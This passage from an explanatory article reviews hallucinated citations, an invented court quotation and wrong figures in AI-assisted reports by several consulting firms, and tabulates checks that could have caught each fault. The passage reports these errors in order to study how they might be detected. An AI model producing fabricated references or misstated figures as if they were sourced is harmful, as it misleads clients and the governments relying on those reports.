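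The *Financial Times* also verified these findings, according to the International Accounting Bulletin. The Decoder reports that PwC Middle East told the newspaper it took accuracy seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". That reply doesn't address the claims about the four governments. GPTZero has since also reported hallucinations in Accenture publications.

#### Which checks could have caught the errors

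Most of these faults were within reach of ordinary automatic checks, although none of those checks catches everything.

| Published fault | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Invented papers and books (Deloitte, EY) | Look up every reference |
| Invented quotation from a judgment (Deloitte) | Search the judgment for the quoted words |
| Two figures for the same quantity (EY) | Have an AI reviewer read the whole document |
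| Real sources that don't support the claims (KPMG, PwC) | Compare each claim with the cited page |
| 13 million charging points instead of 3.58 million (PwC) | Compare the number and what it measures with the source |

A link checker like the one tested by Rao and colleagues would have been little help in checking the claims about Citizen Pulse, because some of the links led to the working home pages of government websites. It couldn't have checked KPMG's references, which gave no web addresses. A reference checker would probably have flagged most of KPMG's list, since 40 of the 45 titles were wrong. But consulting firms often shorten their references, and a reviewer who saw 40 flags might have dismissed them all as differences in style. A simple text search would have helped at PwC, where a web address in one report still contained a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT.

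It isn't known whether the firms ran no checks, used tools that missed the errors, or ignored correct flags. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the references or the claims, but it has no evidence from inside the firm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the AI system behind the KPMG report and the extent of its use as unconfirmed. These cases also can't show how often AI-assisted reports contain such errors, because they came to light only when outsiders examined the reports, and nobody has published how many reports passed the same scrutiny.
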